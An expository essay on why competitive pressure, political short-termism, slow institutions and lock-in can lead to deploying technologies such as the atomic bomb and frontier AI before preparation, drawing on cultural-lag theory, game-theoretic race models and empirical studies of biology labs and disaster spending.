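# Why the pressure to deploy powerful technologies first can outrun institutions

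## The argument and its terms

Governments and companies sometimes deploy a powerful technology before anyone has prepared for its effects or settled how to govern it. Scholars have described versions of this problem for about a century, under names such as cultural lag and the pacing problem. They usually describe technology changing faster than law. A fuller explanation includes the people who decide when to deploy and the rivals they watch when deciding. It covers both weapons and commercial products, including the atomic bomb and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can do a wide variety of tasks in different contexts.

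Deployment means putting a technology into real use, whether publicly or inside the organisation that built it. Preparation is the work people do before deployment to limit harm, such as testing for safety, writing rules, training staff, planning for emergencies and making agreements with rivals.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Those who could deploy a powerful technology gain by being first, so they hurry.
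2. Voters, boards and investors reward leaders for short-term results, so leaders put off preparation.
3. Institutions decide slowly and can attend to only a few matters at once.
4. Once a technology has spread, controlling it is costly or impossible.

Therefore deployment can come before preparation, and before a considered decision about whether and how to use the technology.

The gain in premise 1 is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that comes from being first rather than from being better. A company might win customers who later find it a nuisance to switch, or a state might hold a weapon while its enemy has none. The leader can feel pressure to hurry even when no rival is close, as long as it thinks one might be. If the parties also rush safety work, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because the others might, and all of them end up less safe.

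Premise 2 describes political short-termism, the choice of policies with quick, visible benefits over policies whose larger benefits come later. A leader in this position has little incentive to prepare, because the expense comes this year and success may leave nothing to show for it.

Premise 3 relies on the idea of decision capacity, meaning how many hard questions an institution can settle well in a given time with its staff, knowledge, procedures and attention. The definition includes "well" because any institution can decide quickly by guessing.

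Premise 4 depends on lock-in, which occurs when investment, habits and interests make a technology hard to withdraw or redesign. Lock-in is one half of the Collingridge dilemma of 1980, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises as a choice between intervening early, when the effects are uncertain, and late, when change is expensive.

One way to see how these fit together is to put them on a single clock. Start it when informed people first know that the technology is feasible. Write $d$ for the time of deployment, $p$ for the time when preparation is complete, $q$ for the time of a considered decision, and $l$ for the time of lock-in. The deployer is unprepared if $d < p$ and undecided if $d < q$. Competition makes $d$ smaller. Short-termism makes $p$ larger, because work that starts late finishes late, and limited decision capacity makes $q$ larger. If $p$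 and $q$ still fall before $l$, deployment came too early but people can change course. If $l$ comes first, they have lost the cheap chance to do so. (In practice lock-in is gradual, so $l$ is more of a stretch than a point.)

The conclusion doesn't need all four premises. A technology can spread before a slow legislature acts even if its developer has no rivals, and rivals in enough of a hurry can deploy before a fairly quick regulator responds. It makes sense to consider the four together because they may reinforce one another. A leader who hears that a competitor is six months behind has a much better excuse for skipping preparation, and a regulator busy with many other matters is unlikely to challenge that excuse.

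### Being unprepared and being unable to decide

People often run these failures together, and they call for different remedies.

An institution is unprepared when it has not done work that it could have done in advance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from robotics. Official statistics count industrial robots (177 per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024) but do not record which tasks the robots took over or how the remaining jobs changed. A labour ministry that wanted to respond to those changes would first have to build a system for reporting them, however quickly it could make decisions.

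An institution can also have the laws, staff and facts it needs and still decide too late. In 2001 a US federal appeals court ruled in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The statute was more than a century old and the courts knew how to apply it. But the conduct at issue was six years old, and the judges had to decide what to do about a generation of software that was already obsolete. They remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry."

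That court needed a faster procedure, and more preparation would not have helped it much. The labour ministry needs money and a few years of statistical work, which it can begin before anyone has decided what to do about robots.

Liu splits the general complaint about slow governance into three lags and suggests how to time each. Observational lag runs until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag runs until help reaches the workers or regions that need it. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support, but does not count public statements or preliminary consultations.

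This is a useful discipline, though Liu's categories don't exactly match the two failures. Observational lag is mostly a lack of preparation. Institutional lag involves both failures, because it includes the problem that labour institutions are organised around jobs and firms, while robots often take over tasks within a job. An office with the wrong remit is unprepared even if it works quickly. Liu also concedes that there is still little direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots, so for now his scheme is a plan for measuring the lags.

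A legislature fails, in the sense meant here, when it never gets to the question of whether to regulate a technology. A legislature that studies the technology and decides not to regulate it, because regulation would do more harm than good, has not failed, even if the resulting laws are the same.

### What would refute the claim

The conclusion is that deployment *can* come first, so cases in which a government acted in time don't refute it. But one well-documented case is enough to establish that possibility. The stronger claim worth testing is that these four pressures cause deployment to come first often enough, and in serious enough matters, that governments and developers should plan for it.

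That version could turn out to be false. It would be in trouble if:

- developers with close rivals deployed no sooner, and tested no less, than developers without them;
- voters and boards rewarded preparation, or leaders did it anyway;
- institutions regularly reached considered decisions before deployment, including on hard questions and under competitive pressure;
- governments and firms regularly withdrew or redesigned technologies after wide use, at modest cost.

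Each historical case also has a rival explanation to rule out. The people in charge may have had the time and the means to prepare, understood the risk, and judged it worth taking. In that case, early deployment was a choice, possibly a bad one, and none of the mechanisms described above are needed to explain it.

It is also hard to date a lag, because anyone can find one in hindsight by deciding that the law should have changed sooner. The sociologist who made the idea famous had this problem.

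### Cultural lag

The American William Ogburn first set out the hypothesis of cultural lag systematically in a 1922 book, according to Briggle and Mitcham's *Cultural Lag*. He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from "adaptive culture", the customs, beliefs and laws through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first. The lag is the period of maladjustment that follows, while old customs and laws persist under conditions they no longer suit.

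Ogburn's worked example was the industrial accident. Accidents were few in an economy of farms and handicrafts, so requiring injured workers to sue negligent employers was tolerable. Machinery made injuries common, but the courts had come to let employers defend themselves by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow employee's fault. American states eventually replaced this system with workmen's compensation, an almost automatic payment to the injured. Ogburn judged that the country had needed it since some point between 1850 and 1870. No general state compensation law was in force before 1910, and he took 1915 as the date by which the law had adjusted, which makes the lag about half a century. Applying later accident rates to census figures, he estimated that accidents killed roughly 300,000 men in industrial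 work between 1870 and 1910.

Nobody was waiting for the idea. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Ogburn's reasons for expecting delay lay elsewhere:

- Most state legislatures met only every two years, and the public had to become familiar with a reform before it would accept one.
- One class suffered the injuries, while the whole society, including those who would pay, had to agree to the change.
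- Government stands several steps away from the machinery of industry, so it adjusts later than businesses do.
- People attach approval to their institutions and resist tampering with them.

Inventions build on earlier inventions, so material culture changes faster and faster and the lags accumulate. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary by the Society for the History of Technology, describes new lags appearing even as people eliminate the old ones.

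He allowed that people could work out an adaptation before the material change arrived, but only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. Preparation has a similar meaning here, and is expected to be scarce for a similar reason.

Ogburn's starting date is the weak point in his argument. He had no early accident statistics and admitted that industry had grown without any sharp break, so "1850 to 1870" was his own judgement of when a law should have existed. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, recounts that critics called it subjective, and that it appealed to social scientists partly because it let them take sides while appearing impartial. The concept faded, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived. Liu's starting point, a signal that someone has verified, is easier to defend. For historical cases, the nearest equivalent is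 the day a person with authority to act received a specific warning.

### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the idea its best-known modern form. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant, Allenby and Herkert brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers to discuss what they called the pacing problem. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) quotes Marchant's definition of the problem, which is that science and technology move further and further ahead while the legal and ethical oversight society depends on to govern them responds too slowly.

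In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant describes two consequences. Some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight. Rules can become obsolete simply because lawmakers fail to plan ahead. In 1990 the US Congress set a scale of increasingly strict requirements for states with polluted air and tied it to the ozone standard of the day, although the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency revised the standard in 1997, the scale no longer made sense.

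Marchant saw two basic remedies. Society could slow or stop scientific progress, or it could make the legal system better able to adapt. He thought history showed that slowing science was highly unlikely, especially for technologies of economic, psychological or military value, so he concentrated on ways to help law adapt faster: laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory periodic reviews, specialised courts and independent commissions. Later writers add soft law, which Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines as measures, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, that are not directly enforceable but can create real obligations.

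Ogburn and Marchant differ in scope, timescale and explanation as well as vocabulary. Ogburn considered all of social life, including the family and religion, and described lags that lasted decades. Marchant is concerned with legal and ethical oversight, and even a delay of a few years worries him. Ogburn attributes the lag to inventions multiplying while society adjusts at its old speed, or a little faster. Marchant adds that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower.

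Some doubt that the gap is real, or that closing it would be good. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI development to outstrip governments' regulatory capacity within a decade. That is a forecast, and the same study notes recent research challenging the familiar claim that law lags behind technology. The European Union wrote its data-protection regulation and its AI Act in technology-neutral terms, so they can apply to products that did not exist when legislators voted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the larger danger is the response to technology, because legislators who rush to govern the new may sacrifice the durability and generality that make law valuable. Marchant partly agrees. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, he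 warned against twenty-year statutes for technologies nobody yet understands, because they would be "obsolete in six months."

These objections tell against hasty legislation. They have less force against preparation, most of which (testing, training, collecting data) needs no new statute.

Neither Ogburn nor Marchant supplies premise 1. Neither theory describes anyone deploying earlier than they would like because a rival might get there first. Ogburn's inventors and buyers adopt machines to gain comfort, speed or wealth. Marchant documents the pace of technology with trends such as the doubling of transistors on a chip, and then asks how law should cope with it. His remark about economic and military value comes close to premise 1, but he uses it only to explain why society won't slow science down. Premise 2 does appear, at least for politicians, in Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant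 and colleagues' 2011 book, which observes that legislators are often concerned mainly with re-election.

Work on international relations does contain that element. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a framework called "Anarchy as Architect", in which no authority stands above states, so competition limits which institutions can survive and channels technological change toward whatever helps a state compete. On this view, rivalry partly sets the pace of deployment, so that pace is partly a matter of choice. Rivals who hurry only because the others are hurrying could agree to deploy later without slowing science, an option that Marchant's two remedies leave out.

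## Why competitors hurry

Rivals can all rush to deploy a technology even when each would prefer that nobody did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens. The model was designed for AI, but it fits other races in which the first to finish gains a great deal and a careless winner can harm everyone.

### A race in which safety costs speed

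Suppose $n$ teams compete to build a powerful technology. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, so each unit of safety sets the team back by one unit. The team with the highest score finishes first and deploys. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

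A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival does, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, which is a small advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a decisive one if they range from 0 to 0.5.

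The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth $s(1-e)$ to the team, with its own, worth $s$. The difference is $se$, so the cut brings a benefit of $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
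- With probability $1/n$ it would have won anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster. The cut therefore costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

In equilibrium the two are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution when $\mu \geq en$. Otherwise the probability of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

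With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of $s = 1/2$, so the probability of disaster is 1/2 and each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose total safety, each could expect 1/2. But either team could then gain by cutting safety slightly, which would give the other a reason to cut too.

### What the teams know about each other

In a second version each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A strong team has less need to cut corners, and in equilibrium safety rises with capability: $s = c/k$, where $k = en - e + 1$, again with a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins. Averaging its risk over the capabilities it might have gives

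$$P_{\text{private}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu n}{(n+1)k} & \text{if } \mu < k,\\[2ex] \dfrac{k^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \geq k. \end{cases}$$

In the third version every team knows every capability, and what matters is the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning like that is worth about $s - \Delta$, while losing is worth $s(1-e)$. The runner-up therefore gives up once $s \leq \Delta/e$, and the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$ (or 1, if that is smaller). A leader with a narrow lead takes large risks to keep it. The probability of disaster is

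$$P_{\text{public}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e,\\[2ex] \dfrac{(\mu - e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + 1 & \text{if } \mu \geq e. \end{cases}$$

Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
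| Five teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, $\mu = 4$, $e = 1$ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. A team that expects to win only a fifth of the time has less to lose from a disaster of its own making, while an extra win is worth as much as before. Ignorance also protects less, because five teams that know nothing already drop most of their precautions. (There is an exception. When skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a team that had no need to cut corners. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, disaster has probability 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five.)

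In the model, halving the enmity between teams removes the risk of disaster when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Surprisingly, it still leaves a roughly even chance of disaster when teams know their own capabilities. A team that knows it is weak also knows that cutting corners is its best hope of winning, and two teams that know they are evenly matched both have reason to cut corners.

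The last row separates private from public information. When information is private, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. When information is public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in skill, which happens more often. As skill comes to matter more, the risk under private information falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$, while the risk under public information falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$.

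Nobody can measure $\mu$ or $e$ for a real race, so the directions of these changes matter more than the probabilities. Even the directions depend on what the model leaves out:

- **Regulators.** Nobody outside the race can forbid deployment or demand tests.
- **Time.** Each team chooses its safety level once, and can't wait for safety research to catch up.
- **Liability.** A team that causes a disaster loses no more than anyone else does.
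- **Repeated play.** No team can punish a rival next year for cutting corners this year.

### Luck and desperate laggards

The more capable team doesn't always get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

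$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}},$$

where $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race and $e$ is here the usual mathematical constant. Take two equally capable states, one of which cuts its safety by 0.1. At $m = 1$ its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. At $m = 6$ it rises to 65 per cent, and at $m = 50$ to 99 per cent. Corner-cutting buys almost nothing in the first race and almost certain victory in the last.

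As decisiveness, $m$, grows without limit, the model becomes equivalent to the 2013 one. Contrary to the earlier warning about public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their illustration, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at $m = 6$. When decisiveness is lower, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from a small cut in safety to justify the risk. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

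Sputnik is the paper's example of the dangerous case. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme and had underestimated Soviet progress. The Soviet launch of October 1957 showed everyone that the race was close, and the United States put up a satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. If decisiveness also rises as a project nears success, which the paper describes as likely, two rivals may behave carefully for years and start cutting corners near the end.

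In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two rival states that can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys the technology without waiting, and the danger falls when it draws level.

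They also found that risk compensation can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety work. When a technology becomes safer, a state that had been avoiding the riskiest version may decide that it is now worth using.

The leader can sometimes avoid a race by offering the laggard a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides prefer it to a race. When the advantage of leading is large, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

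### What happens when rivals can respond

Two papers from 2026 add time and repeated choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once one firm has stopped, the other should stop too when the next step would add proportionally less to its profits than it adds in risk. For example, it should stop if another year would add 5 per cent to its profits but carry a 10 per cent chance of losing them all.

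If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. A firm at that limit knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would in fact have been willing to stop.

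Faster detection usually helps here, but when trust is moderate it can do harm at first. Each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and that can break an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. Detection has to become even faster before stopping is safe again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the fastest possible development speed, and there is no risk while the leading firm's technology stays at or below the level that research can handle. When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of $\alpha - \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the effect of a firm's own progress and $\beta$ is the damage from its rival's. When both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Racing therefore adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$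 to the growth rate, and two firms at the same level do better by keeping pace with safety research only if the hazard of racing, suitably averaged over time, is greater than that.

Suppose racing would raise two competing firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. The firms would then prefer to race unless the hazard exceeded 10 per cent a year. Because they count only their own profits, an annual risk of 8 per cent to everyone else wouldn't restrain them.

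When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing is not. When the hazard is intermediate, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, so a large enough danger of mutual disaster can restrain both firms without a regulator. But if a firm can hide what it has built until deployment, it can gain a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

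This finding is compatible with the 2013 result that information is dangerous, because rivals learn different things in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how able their rivals are before making a single choice, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe what their rivals do, so they can respond to restraint with restraint of their own. A policy of openness should therefore focus on conduct, such as pauses and the level of internal systems, and be more careful about publishing who is ahead in a close race.

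These later models are probably too optimistic because they assume that safety research proceeds at the same pace whatever the firms do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt this assumption. Racing leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one appears, and it draws labour away from safety towards capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also holds the rate of safety learning fixed, and acknowledges this as a limitation. If racing slows safety work, competition brings deployment forward and also delays the date when preparation is complete.

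The models also differ on whether a pause is ever in a country's own interest, mostly because they make different assumptions about how bad it is to lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. By that measure, any country that pauses alone loses security, so all of them cut safety to the minimum.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the winner of a safely run race a payoff of 1 and the loser $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. It sets a racing country's safety at 0.85. If that figure is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster is worth zero, two evenly matched countries that both pause can expect $1 - W/2$ each. Breaking the pause gives an expected payoff of at most 0.85, even if it guarantees victory, so neither country has a reason to break it unless $W$ is above 0.3. At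 $W = 1$, the same assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had paused.

### Evidence from structural biology

The best field evidence on whether real competitors behave like the teams in the models comes from laboratories that work out the shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. The field suits this question because teams work in secret, whoever publishes first gets a disproportionate share of the credit, and each structure has objective measures of quality, such as the fineness of detail in the experimental data.

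Hill and Stein first estimated how important each protein looked before anyone began. From facts a researcher would already have known, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, they predicted how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this "potential" with proteins at the 10th. Among some 16,000 structures from ordinary university and industry laboratories, the high-potential ones differed in three ways:

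- They were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, on a base of about 6 per cent.
- Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, when the usual time was around 1.8 years.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from an average structure down to the 24th percentile.

An obvious objection is that important proteins may simply be harder to work out. Allowing for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Nor did careless scientists gravitate to the important problems, since the same scientist did worse work on the high-potential proteins in their own portfolio. (The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.)

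The most informative comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They care less about being first, and published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for other laboratories. The two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did worse work on important ones. Using the consortia as the baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saves more than four months. They consider this estimate conservative because the consortia may feel some competition too.

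The consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while other laboratories spent less time on the important ones. Yet overall the consortia deposited their structures more than a year sooner, probably because they didn't wait to write a paper. Their proteins were also simpler on average. Quick work isn't always careless, but competition seems to take time away from the problems that most deserve it.

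Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Researchers who believed the project was very competitive planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

This is good evidence that close rivals deploy sooner and test less, although the rivals here are scientists seeking credit rather than companies or governments. The harm was also repairable, which may not be true of a technology that has become locked in. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of 1.5 to 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

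### How much being first is worth

If finishing first brings little reward, it makes sense to let a faster rival go ahead. In biology, the winner gets less than all of the reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. iSchools, an association of information schools, reports that the losing teams' work was also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal.

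In business, pioneers often do badly. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis traced the histories of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including defunct brands that earlier research had missed. Almost half of the market pioneers had failed. The early market leaders, which did much better in the long run, had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

The economist Raghuram Rajan made a similar argument about AI in Mint in 2026. He thinks the first laboratory to build a fully self-improving system will gain a month or two, not the permanent lead that many people in the industry expect, because the lead already changes hands regularly, laboratories hire each other's staff, and a follower may find a technique that takes it past the leader. He allows for one exception, a winner that disables or destroys its competitors.

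The case for racing depends on that exception. A company that comes second in a consumer market can usually try again, but a state may not get that chance if its enemy alone holds a decisive weapon. Brand histories are poor evidence about the second case. Rajan also suggests that the heads of AI laboratories race partly because none of them trusts the others with so much power. This motive, called enmity in the 2013 model, would be just as strong if coming first were shown to earn little money.

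Fast followers can have two opposing effects on the leader's safety, which is $\Delta/e$ in the public-information race. If second place is nearly as good as first, $e$ is smaller, so the leader can be safer. But fast followers are also close behind, so $\Delta$ is smaller too. If both are halved, the leader's safety doesn't change.

### Whether customers and courts reward safety

The 2013 model assumes that safety only slows a team down, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. If customers pay extra for a safe product, and a team thereby recovers half the progress it gives up, its score becomes $c - s/2$ and the no-information equilibrium doubles to $s = 2\mu/(en)$. The two teams that faced an even chance of disaster would then choose total safety. A court could achieve the same result by making the team that causes a disaster pay a penalty as large as the prize.

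Premise 1 therefore holds only if the market and the courts penalize companies too little for the risks they take, which is often the case. Customers can reward only the safety they can observe before buying, and they have little reason to pay to protect bystanders. A court can collect only from a company that survives, and only up to what the company owns, so liability does least to deter the largest disasters. Even in aviation, where passengers and airlines care a great deal about crashes, Boeing hurried an aircraft into service to compete with one from Airbus.

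Researchers can design experiments in which careless players bear their own risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which a company advances by 1 point in a round if it develops safely and by 1.5 points if it doesn't. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and at the end a company that took risks may lose everything it has earned, without affecting its rival. Human players varied more than advanced language models, which went to extremes. This is a reason to be cautious about any model of competition that gives every competitor the same temperament.

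### Races that people only believe in

Some critics think that talk of a race causes much of the harm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of race rhetoric, which can make governments and companies behave as if they were in one. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argued that claims of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence went well beyond the evidence about what China was pursuing.

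Premise 1 holds even if the critics are right, because competitors act on what they believe about their rivals, and a false belief can produce the same haste as a true one. According to iSchools, Hill and Stein surveyed 877 biologists and found that they greatly overestimated both how likely they were to lose a race and how bad the consequences would be. On average, the biologists put the chance of losing at 27 per cent. Some of the corner-cutting in biology was therefore probably a response to rivals who didn't exist, just as fear of a German atomic bomb drove American work on one.

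The "missile gap" shows the same thing between states. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe it was behind, and estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building faster. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

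Underestimating a rival's progress can prevent a race. South Africa developed its nuclear weapons in secret and assembled the first in 1979. None of its rivals started a programme in response, because they didn't know how far behind they were.

The remedy depends on whether the race is real. Rivals in a real race need an agreement that each can check. If the race is imaginary, better intelligence or an honest demonstration might be enough, provided it comes early. The United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet lead in missiles had never existed, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles of its own. Officials may have had other reasons for wanting them by then, but correcting the original mistake didn't stop the build-up.

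## Why leaders put off preparation

A leader who faces no rival may still be slow to prepare. Preparation costs money now, its success is hard to see, and the benefit may come only after the leader has left office.

If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of striking in any given year, it has a 64 per cent chance of striking within fifty years, so the country would be wise to prepare. But a leader with four years left has a 92 per cent chance of leaving office before it strikes, and will probably fund preparations without needing them. A chief executive who reports to investors every quarter has much the same problem. Delay rarely looks reckless at the time because it usually means waiting for a slightly better moment. For example, some members of Congress wanted to take up AI after the midterm elections.

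At least three things could cause the delay, and they call for different remedies:

- Voters may not reward preparation. Reformers would then have to change voters' minds, or give the decision to someone who doesn't have to win elections.
- Leaders may wrongly believe that voters don't reward it. Better polling would help, and so would a few politicians who campaigned on prevention and won.
- Leaders may be unable to bind their successors. There is less point in filling a warehouse if the next government can let it run down, and a successor may not even know what there is to continue, as Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb when he became president. The remedy here is a law, fund or institution that is hard to undo.

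### What American voters reward

Most of the evidence about voters comes from natural disasters, because storms and earthquakes strike regardless of who holds office and governments record what they spend before and after. The best-known study, Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), covers the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every county.

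Healy and Malhotra went through the descriptions of federal spending programmes and sorted them into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, training for firefighters, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. (They left out a large programme of firefighting grants that grew after the attacks of September 2001, since much of it concerned terrorism. Including it made little difference.) They then estimated this equation:

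$$V_{ct} = \alpha + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + \gamma_c + \eta_t + u_{ct}$$

Here $V_{ct}$ is the percentage of the vote that the president's party won in county $c$ in year $t$. $D$, $R$ and $P$ are disaster damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the three years before the election, on a logarithmic scale because a few counties receive very large sums. The term $\gamma_c$ removes lasting differences between counties, $\eta_t$ removes anything that affected the whole country that year, and $u_{ct}$ is what the equation does not explain. The equation therefore compares a county in a term when it received a lot of money with the same county in a term when it received less.

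Relief spending won votes for the president's party. The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.45, so raising relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person raised the party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, a vote costs roughly 27,000 dollars. For preparedness spending, the estimate of $\beta_3$ was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error rules out a reward close to the one for relief.

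They estimated separately what preparedness is worth. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the following term by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars a term, and preparedness spending averaged 670 million dollars over two terms. In millions of dollars, the saving for each dollar spent is

$$\frac{0.00105 \times 47{,}000}{0.01 \times 670} \approx 7.37.$$

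A levee also prevents damage in later electoral terms. After allowing for interest of 4 per cent a year and wear of 6 per cent, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about 15 dollars for each dollar spent on preparedness. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and only 195 million on preparedness.

The 15-dollar figure is an average over projects that governments chose to fund. If they funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less, but it would have to save far less to be a bad investment.

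The finding about votes is harder to interpret because voters can reward only what they know about, and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. They did rule out some other explanations. Voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so they weren't simply crediting the wrong president. Large projects did no better than small ones. Voters also didn't give extra weight to money spent in the last year before the election, whereas truly short-sighted voters would have.

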